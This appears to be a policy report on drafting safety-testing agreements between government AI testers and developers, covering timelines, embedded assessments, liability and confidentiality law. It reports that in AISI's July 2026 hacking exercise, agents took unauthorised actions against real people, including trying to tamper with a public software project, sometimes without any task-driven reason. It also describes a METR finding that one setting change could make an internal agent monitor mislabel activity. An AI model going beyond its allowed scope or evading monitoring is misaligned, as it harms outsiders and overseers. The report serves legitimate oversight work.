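CAISI shares some of its work with the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since the group was founded in November 2024. The first members came from the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.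 The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

This arrangement brings in knowledge that an office of CAISI's size could not hold. The Energy Department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons scientists, for example, and NIH has biologists. But a developer that signs with one small office at NIST may find that staff from a dozen agencies want to use its model, and some of those agencies have uses for it besides testing. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that can hack and has no safeguards could be a valuable tool for it.

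The agreement should therefore restrict every agency to testing and name the agencies that may take part. CAISI would reasonably want to add an agency quickly if, for example, testers found that a model had an unexpected skill in chemistry. To allow this, both sides could approve a list of agencies in advance and require a day's notice before a listed agency joins. NIST's public statement that evaluators from across government may participate does not show whether the May 2026 agreements contain any such limits.

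Tests in classified environments, which those agreements support, need their own terms. The parties have to decide whether the model will run on a government computer, which means the developer hands over a copy, or on the company's own equipment after the government has approved it for secret work. The developer also needs employees with security clearances to receive the results. The testers should promise an unclassified summary for everyone else at the company, with enough detail for engineers to fix the flaw. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer has argued that private testing organizations cannot replace government reviews because they lack the clearances and the capacity. A small developer that has never done secret work could lack them too.

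### How long testers actually get

Anthropic has reported short testing periods for external evaluators. They had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the newsletter writer miclchen collected figures for two later models from their system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, AISI began on 13 November 2025 and tested for eight days, while CAISI had a one-week window with at least two or three days of red-teaming. Anthropic released the model on 24 November, about three days after AISI's tests ended. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, AISI had three working days and CAISI again had a week.

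Apollo Research, one of the private evaluators, received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in the second half of January. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Other evaluators that run out of time can also decline to give a verdict, and an agreement should protect that choice, because a hurried "no serious problems found" may reassure people more than it should.

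All these figures concern Anthropic, so they do not show what is normal across the industry. A company that publishes short periods should not look worse than one that publishes none. A week can be enough for some purposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges that testers can find obvious weaknesses and bring out some of a model's abilities in a short time. Short tests also make it easier for developers to keep their launch dates. But a week is much less suitable for building a new experiment around a skill that nobody expected.

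The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to give external evaluators longer, at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The same paper notes that the developer may change the model so much during that time that the version the evaluators tested is too different from the product. A long period is therefore much less useful if the developer can replace the model near the end.

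### A testing calendar

Suppose a developer gives a public testing body access to a model 30 days before release. The testers spend five days setting up accounts, computers and tests, then 16 days testing an early version. The final version arrives nine days before release. Retesting takes four days, and the developer takes three more to check the report for errors and trade secrets, which leaves two days for fixes.

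| Step in the invented example | With a 30-day window | With a 10-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Access opens | 30 days before release | 10 days before release |
| Set-up ends | 25 days before | 5 days before |
| Final version arrives | 9 days before | 9 days before, during set-up |
| Tests of the final version end | 5 days before | 1 day before |
| Developer finishes checking the report | 2 days before | 2 days after release |
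| Time left for fixes | 2 days | None |

Even the 30-day window leaves only two days between the end of the developer's check of the report and the launch. In that time engineers might adjust a filter, but they could hardly retrain a model, and the testers would have no time to check that the fix worked. If the final version came three days late, the developer would finish checking the report the day after the launch.

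The 10-day window is too short, since set-up, testing and checking take 12 days. The tests would also be worse, because the model would get only four days of testing in total. Four days is plausible for a retest, when the testers have already spent 16 days with an earlier version and know where to look. Cutting set-up to two days would leave only one day for fixes, so faster paperwork would help but not solve the problem.

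The most helpful term is a freeze, in which the developer promises not to change the model after an agreed date except to repair flaws. If the freeze began on the day access opened, the 30-day calendar would leave 22 days for tests and fixes after set-up and the three-day check. But engineers could not make late improvements during that month, and developers in a close race will resist giving those up. Freezing the model two weeks before release may be a more realistic demand.

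When the model does change, retest rights require the developer to tell the testers about any change above an agreed size and let them repeat the relevant tests. The clause should also cover repairs, because a repair can fail or create a new weakness. Without retest rights, a developer could truthfully announce that a government body had tested its model, even though the testers never saw the version on sale.

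The third useful clause ties the release date to delivery. The parties might agree that the developer will launch no earlier than 14 days after it delivers the final version. Four days would go to the retest, three to the developer's check, five to repairs and two to testing them. If the developer delivered the model three days late, the launch would move back three days. With a fixed launch date, the same delay would cut the testers' time, so the developer would have little reason to deliver on time.

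Developers could fairly worry that slow officials would delay a valuable product, so the testers need a deadline as well. Gottheimer's bill gives the government 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and lets the developer deploy the model if the government does not finish in time. An agreement can use the same terms, but the period should start only when the testers have working access to the agreed version. Otherwise, a developer could use up the period by sending incomplete files.

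An easier way to improve any schedule is for the testers to promise to report a serious flaw on the day they find it, without waiting for the full report. In the 30-day example, the engineers would then have about two and a half weeks before release to fix a flaw found in the first week of testing.

### Working inside the company

Most outside testers work remotely, sending questions to a model through an online interface. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the company's offices.

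The first such assessment of a leading AI developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). METR found that changing a single setting could cause the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. This flaw would have been very hard for an outsider to find because it depended on how Anthropic had built its internal systems.

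METR and the research organisation Redwood Research did the second assessment at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but needed six to clear up questions and deal with limitations in early versions of their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to review, plus 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used. This was too much to read, so the evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Any public testing body that wants this kind of access should agree beforehand who pays for such analysis.

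The evaluators at OpenAI also could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure. Working on site does not guarantee good access, so an agreement for an embedded assessment needs the same detailed list of systems and documents as one for remote tests.

METR and Redwood Research are private bodies. Their work shows that a developer can host outsiders without disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the same company would host a government official. A company might fear that an official would pass what they saw to a regulator or prosecutor. Charnock and colleagues do cite government precedents, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. But those inspectors have a legal right to be there, and neither CAISI nor AISI has a similar right at AI companies.

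Remote and embedded testing carry different security risks. Remote testers need passwords or digital keys that someone could steal, whereas embedded evaluators can use company laptops in a locked room. But embedded evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the test. Developers can limit this risk by keeping evaluators apart from unrelated work and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

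Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because internal systems change constantly and the findings of a three-week visit can soon be out of date. To protect evaluators' independence, they suggest rotating the staff or having colleagues outside the company review the findings, since an evaluator who stays for months may grow friendly with the people whose work they judge. They think less of visits that need the developer's agreement, since a company may invite evaluators when it expects good results.

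Remote access is often enough for the tests that governments do now. Charnock and colleagues themselves say that pre-deployment tests typically need only an online connection to the final version of the model. Embedded work is more useful for finding out whether a developer can control models inside its own company. A sensible agreement for a public testing body would provide remote access to every covered model and a right to visit after a serious incident or a major change in internal systems. Officials who already had the company's security clearance and a working laptop there could also save several of the five set-up days in the invented calendar.

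### When the test causes harm

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, 19 in total by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect and it admitted that the margin between success and failure had been narrow in several cases.

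Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run out of 35. These figures suggest a difference between the models but do not measure it well, because the runs were not independent. Some agents used what earlier ones had left online.

Responsibility for containing a test should fall on whoever controls the computers, which in this case was AISI. It had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI said it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its staff shut down the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and the exercise had no dedicated monitor. The main problem was the delay before discovery, so an agreement that requires the tester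 to act "within one hour of discovery" should also require live monitoring.

Three American agencies published guidance on such incidents on 16 October. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting an agent to approved internet addresses, sending its traffic through a monitored gateway and preparing a way to shut it down, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance also advises organisations to preserve the model and the test environment for investigators after an incident, and to check their controls before restarting any agents. ExecutiveGov reported that the guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. AISI has announced similar changes, including live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The parties to a testing agreement can make such practices binding by including them in its terms, and should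 do so whenever a developer removes safeguards for the test.

The tester is also well placed to warn victims, since it has the records of what the agents did. AISI told GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, before it published its report, and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agent had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. The American practices recommend that organisations share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, but do not require it. An agreement should set a time limit for telling the victims and the developer, perhaps a day, and should not let either party delay a warning in order to protect its reputation. The developer needs to know quickly because its own staff or customers may be running the same model.

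AISI's public account does not say who would have paid for the damage if the attempts had succeeded. There is a strong case for holding the tester responsible, because it chose to allow internet access and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could finish only by going beyond the intended task. But in other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to finish the exercise properly. If the developer had known of such behaviour and not disclosed it, it should pay part of the damages.

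Parties usually settle in advance who will pay for harm by agreeing to an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Clause 7.2 of the CRADA template that NIST published for its consortium is an example. In CRADAs, the company normally indemnifies the government against claims that arise when the company uses the results of the joint work, for example in a product. That is a poor fit for July's events, in which a government body ran the test and strangers were the likely victims. If a similar accident happened at CAISI, a developer that had signed a broad indemnity could have to pay for the government's own mistakes, while a narrow indemnity might not apply at all.

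The US government can rarely promise an unlimited indemnity, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. Victims could try to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for harm that federal employees cause through negligence. However, that act excludes claims based on many decisions that involve official discretion. It also excludes claims that arise abroad, and a victim such as a volunteer who maintains public software may well live in another country.

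Charnock et al. and Brundage et al. both recommend a safe harbour, which protects testers from legal action for good-faith work within agreed limits. A developer can grant one in the agreement, which is worthwhile because testers who fear a lawsuit may avoid the most revealing experiments. But the developer can waive only its own claims, not those of GitHub or of a stranger whose computer an agent attacks, and neither party can authorise a break-in at another company.

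The fairest arrangement is probably for the party that runs the test environment to compensate outsiders first, up to a stated limit covered by reserves or insurance. It could then recover part of the cost from the other party if that party had hidden a known danger or sent the wrong version of the model. Victims would not have to wait while a government and a developer argued over whether the test or the model was at fault. Insurance may be hard to get, since insurers have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. A public testing body may find it easier to set aside a modest fund in its own budget.

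## Writing the confidentiality terms

Testers may learn things that somebody will want to keep secret, such as how a developer built a filter, how an attacker could bypass it, or that it doesn't work well. A testing agreement therefore has to settle what each side may disclose, to whom and when.

NIST announced CAISI's agreements without publishing their text, so the most useful public example is Article 4 of its consortium's CRADA template. NIST has since sent the original members an amendment, so the terms now in force may differ. A testing agreement needs much the same parts as Article 4, and either side could abuse most of them.

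### Article 4, part by part

The article first defines proprietary information, broadly a party's scientific, business or financial information. Without a definition, the promise of secrecy could cover everything the parties told each other, including the names of people at a meeting.

The definition matters most for information that did not exist before the test. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, has a similar template, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*. Its definition includes data created under the agreement, while the consortium's does not. In a safety test, those data are largely the results, so a developer that signed the NCCoE wording could argue that its bad score was confidential. A testing agreement should state explicitly that scores and conclusions are not proprietary. The form for NIST's ARIA programme partly does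 this by describing the tested systems' responses as non-proprietary.

Six exceptions narrow the consortium's definition. Such exceptions usually cover information that is already public, that the recipient already had, obtained lawfully from someone else, or worked out independently, or that the owner has agreed to release. They stop a developer from handing over a published paper and then objecting when the testers cite it. A recipient can abuse the exception for independent work by claiming it would have found the secret anyway. Testers should therefore keep dated records of what they knew before the developer's documents arrived.

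A party that wants its information protected also has to mark it as proprietary. Marking means the tester does not have to guess what is confidential, but a developer can easily mark everything. A tester who thinks a marked page is harmless then has to argue about it, probably while busy with the next model. An agreement can discourage careless marking by requiring a reason and an expiry date for each label. If the testers then find a label on something like a published manual, they could return the whole batch and make the developer review it again.

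Developers face the opposite danger, that a secret will go unprotected because it wasn't marked. An engineer who explains a filter over the phone hasn't marked anything, and nobody can mark every line of a long log. The terms can reasonably let a developer label a log as a whole, and allow the developer about ten days to confirm in writing that something its staff said was a secret.

Article 4 limits sharing with contractors too. Public testing bodies hire outside specialists, who may also work for a competing developer or handle material carelessly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone, though there was no evidence of malicious use. However, if every contractor needs the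 developer's consent, the developer can block the specialists a small testing body depends on. The parties can avoid this by approving a list of contractors before the test, all bound by the same terms.

The recipient then promises its "best efforts" to protect what it receives. This wording is fair to a tester that takes every sensible precaution and still loses data to a foreign intelligence service. But it also gives a careless tester an excuse, because the parties may disagree about what best efforts required. The agreement should therefore set minimum security requirements. Hurel and colleagues suggest several suitable measures, including hardware security keys, passwords that expire automatically when the test ends, and a duty to report any breach.

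Before a party publishes results, the other has 30 days to review them. The review gives the other party time to find a trade secret in the draft or apply for a patent, since early publication can destroy patent rights in many countries. For a safety test, 30 days is too long. In the previous section's invented calendar, the testers finish with the final version five days before release, so a 30-day review would hold back their report until 25 days after release. A developer could extend the review by asking for a change on the last day and treating the revised draft as a new document. A better clause would allow one review of five working days, after which silence counts as consent.

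Confidentiality terms can also protect the government's reputation. Under the amended consortium agreement, members may describe their part in the consortium only in wording that NIST supplies, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The wording states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. This stops a company from using its membership as an advertisement. But members must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance, so a researcher who wants to criticise the consortium's methods may need permission from the body that runs it.

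Finally, Article 4 preserves the rights of whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation. US law requires non-disclosure agreements for federal employees to state that they do not override the right to report certain matters to Congress or an inspector general. These matters include violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A manager therefore cannot use the agreement to deter a scientist from reporting a dangerous result that the scientist believes the office has concealed.

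But the clause creates no new rights. A CAISI scientist who took a trade secret to an inspector general would be in a much stronger legal position than one who gave it to a newspaper. The developer's own staff have to rely on other laws. Since 2016 a federal statute has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap by protecting safety staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that bars the worker from making a protected disclosure.

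In a testing agreement, each side could promise not to punish its own staff for reporting a serious danger to a named official on the other side. Someone might misuse this channel in a quarrel with a manager, but the official can reject weak complaints.

### The limits of any promise

Even a well-drafted clause cannot guarantee secrecy, because a court or legislature can demand information from either party. The exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act, for example, do not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. Charnock and colleagues recommend clear procedures for legally compelled disclosure. The most useful one would require the tester to tell the developer about a demand immediately, where the law allows, so that the developer can object or ask for a closed hearing.

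Information also gets out without anyone's permission. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. A developer can sue over a leak, but no court can delete every copy. Testers who change jobs also remember what they have read. A clause can require testers to handle information carefully and give early warning of a leak, but a developer that needs to be certain information won't get out has to withhold it.

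### American disclosure law

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company, if that information is privileged or confidential.

For decades, courts often treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

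A confidentiality clause can serve as evidence that the government gave an assurance of confidentiality, as well as a promise between the parties. This makes a broad clause more valuable to a developer, because the developer no longer has to show that disclosure would help a competitor. But officials cannot make a document exempt from disclosure just by promising to keep it secret. For example, if the developer has already described its filter in a public blog post, the information in that post is not confidential.

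The exemption also requires the information to come from outside the government. A score that CAISI's scientists calculated in their own tests is arguably the government's information, although the agency could withhold any part that would reveal what the developer supplied. Officials may still have other grounds for refusing, such as Exemption 5, which protects drafts and internal advice. A requester may therefore get the final score but not the internal debate over how to describe it.

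The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises them to do so. An employee who breaks the Act must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. Courts have treated the Act as covering roughly the same information as Exemption 4, so an official who decides that the exemption applies usually cannot choose to release the information anyway. A developer can also go to court to stop a release that it considers unlawful. These rules protect developers well, but they also encourage officials to withhold too much, because officials risk prosecution for releasing a secret and very little for withholding a harmless page.

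CRADAs have two further rules, in 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7). The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner, and the law sets no time limit on this duty. The laboratory may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years if the same information would have been confidential coming from the partner. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, an online summary of the statute, combines these two rules, so a reader could think that a partner's secrets lose protection after five years. The summary also mentions periods of up to 30 years in special cases, such as certain nuclear information.

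The five-year rule could make a CRADA attractive to a developer that expects bad results. If a laboratory agreed that a poor score from 2026 qualified for protection, the laboratory could exempt it from freedom-of-information requests until 2031, long after the developer had replaced the model. But the protection is optional, so a public testing body can commit in the agreement not to use it for scores and conclusions.

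American law protects trade secrets more clearly than it protects dangerous methods. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy withhold data on its explosives stores under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel rules, even though the Navy feared that disclosure would endanger the public. If CAISI's own testers worked out how to make a model design a pathogen, the agency would probably have to classify the method or find another statute that allowed secrecy. It should decide which before the test begins, because testers cannot safely circulate a report until they know it can be kept secret.

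### British and European law

AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 43 of the Act exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. Section 24 exempts information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security. Both exemptions are subject to a public-interest test, so the department may refuse a request only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

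Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else and could not release without committing a breach of confidence that a court would recognise. The Act's public-interest test does not apply, but the public interest can be a defence under the law of confidence. Secrecy is then the default, and the case for disclosure has to be stronger. Information that the testers produced themselves would not normally qualify, as under the American Exemption 4, so AISI would need other grounds for withholding its own scores.

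A much stricter rule applies to information that comes from, or relates to, the security and intelligence bodies listed in section 23. These include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre, which is one of AISI's partners. The Act applies no public-interest test to this information, so an entire joint report might stay secret even if only a few paragraphs were sensitive. AISI could reduce this problem by writing its own findings in a separate document.

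Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality that does not depend on an agreement with the developer. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts who evaluate a model for the AI Office. They must protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Early deletion reduces the damage from a break-in, but it could also remove records needed to check the evaluation later.

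Article 78 allows exceptions to trade secrecy in the cases listed in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest. People who want to see an evaluation report have to request it under a separate regulation on access to EU documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This test is less favourable to requesters than section 43 of the British Act, which requires disclosure even when the public interests for and against it are equal.

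### One test, four findings

Suppose a public testing body examines an unreleased model and reports four findings. First, the developer trained its filter by a method that its rivals do not know. Second, a certain series of requests makes the model break into office networks through an unpatched flaw in a popular program. Third, the filter stopped only 62 of 100 attacks. Fourth, the developer's records show that selected customers had the model nine days before the company finished its own hacking tests, although it had publicly promised to finish them first.

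| Finding in the invented example | Who may see it at first | When others may see it | Ground for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | The developer and the testers who need it | When the developer agrees or the label expires | Commercial harm |
| Attack on networks | The developer, the program's maker and the cyber security agencies | In outline, once users have had time to install a repair | Danger to strangers |
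| Score of 62 out of 100 | The developer and the body that oversees the testers | On release, or six months after the test if that comes first | Time to repair the filter |
| Broken promise | The developer, the overseeing body and any regulator with power to act | With the report, after the developer has had ten working days to reply | None, apart from secrets in the records |

The training method is the easiest of the four. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would protect it in the United States, sections 41 and 43 in Britain, and Article 78 in the EU. The public loses little if the report refers only to "a confidential training method". The confidential label could expire after two years unless the developer gives a reason to renew it, since the method may well be common knowledge by then.

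The attack is more urgent, because criminals may find the same flaw. The program's maker has not signed the agreement, and the developer may not want it to hear about the unreleased model, but the testers can describe the flaw without naming the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which those who find a weakness tell those who can repair it before telling the public. They would also require testers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. A government tester should inform the cyber security agencies within the same period.

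If the testers had instead found instructions for a biological weapon, the method might have to stay secret indefinitely. Section 24 could justify this in Britain, and Article 78's protection of public security could justify it in the EU. In the United States, the government would probably have to classify the method. The report could still state that the model gave dangerous help with biology, because that would not help anyone build a weapon.

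The developer will probably object most to publishing the score. It could argue that 62 out of 100 will frighten customers and that the figure applies to an early version. A short delay would address the second objection by giving the developer time to repair the filter. If a retest stops 95 attacks, the report should give both figures. Losing customers is a poor reason to keep the score secret after release, because customers would be relying on the filter. Under section 43, the department might well accept that publication would harm the developer commercially and still conclude that the public interest favours publication.

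The six-month limit applies if the developer postpones or cancels the launch. The developer's staff may be using the model in the meantime, and the testers should be able to publish the score without revealing what the product would have been.

A developer's broken promise is not a trade secret, but the evidence for it comes from records the developer supplied in confidence. Many agreements allow a recipient to use information only for the stated purpose, so if that purpose is testing, the developer could object when the testers show the records to a regulator. NIST's ARIA form goes further by ruling out the use of ARIA tests for oversight or certification. That makes sense for exploratory research, where NIST wants companies to submit unfinished systems, but similar wording in a safety-testing agreement could prevent officials from acting on what they find.

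The agreement should therefore allow the testers to report evidence of illegal conduct or a false public statement about safety to a named regulator. Developers may object that they will share fewer records if any document can start an investigation. To reduce this risk, the exception should cover only breaches of the law and of public promises about safety, and the developer should have a chance to explain. The nine days, for example, may have been a clerical error. But if a developer refuses to share records because they contradict its public promises, the testers have a good reason to want them.

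Courts may also be unsympathetic to secrecy. English judges have long refused to enforce confidences that hide serious wrongdoing, although the case for disclosure is weaker for a broken voluntary promise than for a crime. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. Officials therefore could not properly classify the score or the broken promise just because it was embarrassing.

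### Redacting secrets and vetoing findings

A right to redact lets a developer remove a specific secret from a report, such as how it trained its filter. Developers need this right because testers cannot always tell which technical detail would help a rival. A right of veto would also let the developer remove the test score or stop the report altogether, and so decide what the public learns about its own product.

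Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact sensitive information from evaluators' public reports. The evaluator keeps editorial control, so the developer cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and the evaluator must state in the report whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. This last rule is especially useful because readers cannot judge that for themselves without seeing the redacted text.

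A developer's right to redact can become a veto over the findings. If the agreement lets the developer remove "sensitive" information without defining the term, the developer can claim that a test score is sensitive. It might instead leave a score of 62 in the report but remove the number of attempts, without which readers can't interpret the score. If the agreement forbids publication until both sides approve the text, the developer can block the report by never replying. The parties can prevent this by listing the grounds for redaction, stating that no ground covers a conclusion, and setting a date after which the testers may publish.

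The parties also need an arbitrator to settle disagreements over redactions quickly. A retired judge or a technical expert with security clearance could read the disputed passage and decide within five days. Neither the tester nor the developer should decide alone, because the tester may underestimate the value of a commercial secret and the developer has an obvious interest in the outcome. If the developer refuses to show the arbitrator a passage, it should lose the right to redact that passage.

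Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted report while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. They would also give the company a structured process for correcting factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In the example, if the developer showed that the filter had stopped 64 attacks, the auditor would correct the number, but the developer could not have "performed poorly" changed to "performed as expected". A developer that disagrees with the judgement can publish its own reply beside the report.

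Governments can suppress findings too, as CAISI's halt to publishing its reports suggests. If the agreement sets grounds and deadlines only for withholding the developer's secrets, officials can still withhold an embarrassing report indefinitely. The publication date should bind both sides, and the tester should have to state publicly when it withholds a report on security grounds, even if it cannot explain the details. The agreement should also limit what the developer may publish about the test, so that it cannot advertise that the government tested its model, or quote the best score, while the rest of the report remains secret.

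### Testing without seeing the data

Some of these disputes do not arise if the testers never receive the confidential information. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for analysing data across organisational boundaries. They will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the test questions have to stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that the work will use PySyft, OpenMined's software that lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying them.

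In a typical arrangement of this kind, the developer keeps its data on its own server. The testers write a program and try it on made-up data in the same format. The developer checks the program and runs it on the real data, and the testers receive only the agreed result. In the filter example, the testers might learn that the filter missed 38 of 100 attacks without reading the customer conversations that contained them.

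The testers may also have secrets. If their questions draw on classified intelligence, the testers cannot send those questions to a server where the developer's engineers can read them. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can help. The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the testers load their encrypted questions. The chip hides the contents from the computer's owner while the test runs. It can also produce a signed statement of which software is inside, and each side can check this statement before sending anything.

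Such methods reduce the number of people who have to keep a promise, but they do not remove the need for trust. The testers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to read the chip's memory from outside. The signed statement can identify the model in the enclave, but it does not prove that customers will get the same one. If the developer supplies a file of 100 recorded attacks but leaves out the 50 worst, even a flawless calculation will not reveal the omission. The results can also leak information, because someone who asks thousands of narrow questions can sometimes reconstruct the data from the answers.

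Privacy-preserving tools are also much better suited to tests where the testers know exactly what they want to calculate. An investigator reading an AI agent's records to find out why it did something strange does not know in advance which line will matter, and so needs to see the text. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. But the testers would then have to trust the summary, and during their assessment at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents were often unreliable at this kind of work.

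NIST has announced the research with OpenMined but no results. The announcement mentions measuring gains in workforce productivity as a possible use and does not specifically mention tests for dangerous capabilities. The collaboration is an encouraging sign of interest, but it does not yet show that CAISI can run a secret hacking test on a secret model this way.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is more immediately useful to someone drafting an agreement. The framework draws on 39 experts, many of whom met in three workshops between October and December 2025. It distinguishes three levels of access. At the black-box level, evaluators can only send requests to the model and read its answers. At the grey-box level, they get partial access to its inner workings. At the white-box level, they can examine everything, including the weights, the numbers that determine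 how the model behaves. More access allows better testing but also increases how much could be stolen.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft or tampering. They consider permission to change the model's internal workings the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove a safeguard or insert a hidden weakness. Sending requests to the model and reading evaluation results carry the least risk overall. However, a competitor could still collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, and the framework rates the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high.

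These ratings can keep security measures in proportion. A developer should not demand the same precautions for a table of scores as for a copy of the weights. It would also be a mistake to limit every tester to black-box access just because that is safer, since a model that behaves well under questioning may have a weakness that only its inner workings reveal. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) criticises the usual outside tests for "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe", though this is a little unfair to testers who make a model attack a practice network and watch what happens.

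The framework is a limited guide for governments because it covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so it does not deal with freedom-of-information law or classified tests. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, although evaluators and academics did too. The paper calls its ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. A drafter can use the ratings to decide which precautions to discuss first, but they are not measurements.

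The framework also makes the developer responsible for every technical security control, such as enclaves, restricted connections and automatic password expiry, while the two sides share responsibility for the contractual controls. This is practical because the developer usually owns the computers, but it also lets the developer control what the testers can see. The developer could use a security setting to hide a problem or slow the work down. The agreement should let the testers inspect the controls, keep their own record of every refused request, and note in the report any restriction that weakened the test.

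## Monitoring the agreement and answering to the public

A testing agreement may require 14 days of access to the final version of a model, a reply to every finding and a retest of every repair. If somebody wants to check a year later whether all this happened, the people who did the work may have left, and the evidence will be scattered through the email of two organisations. The parties therefore need a shared log, separate from the test reports, and must decide who else may read it.

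### What to write down

The log needs six kinds of entry. The examples in the table are invented and continue the case of the filter that at first stopped only 62 of 100 attacks.

| Record | Invented entry | What an outsider can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Access promised and given | Promised 14 days with the final version, gave 11 | Sometimes the days given, hardly ever the promise |
| Versions tested | Early version from 4 May, final version from 20 May, each with and without the filter | Sometimes that testers had an early version, but not how it differed from the product |
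| Findings delivered | 12 May: filter stopped 62 of 100 attacks, rated serious | Examples that the developer or the tester chooses to publish |
| Developer's response | 14 May: accepted, repair due on 20 May | Examples in the developer's own accounts |
| Fixes retested | 26 May: repaired filter stopped 95 of 100 attacks | Seldom |
| Disputes escalated | 15 May: developer refused server records, senior officials agreed on a summary | Almost nothing, unless someone tells a reporter |

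Outsiders can check very little about how an agreement is carried out, and most of what they can check comes from the developer. Readers of Anthropic's system card know that AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, but not how many days the company had promised, so they can't tell whether it gave AISI extra time or broke the agreement. The public learned from the Financial Times that AISI had missed the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.

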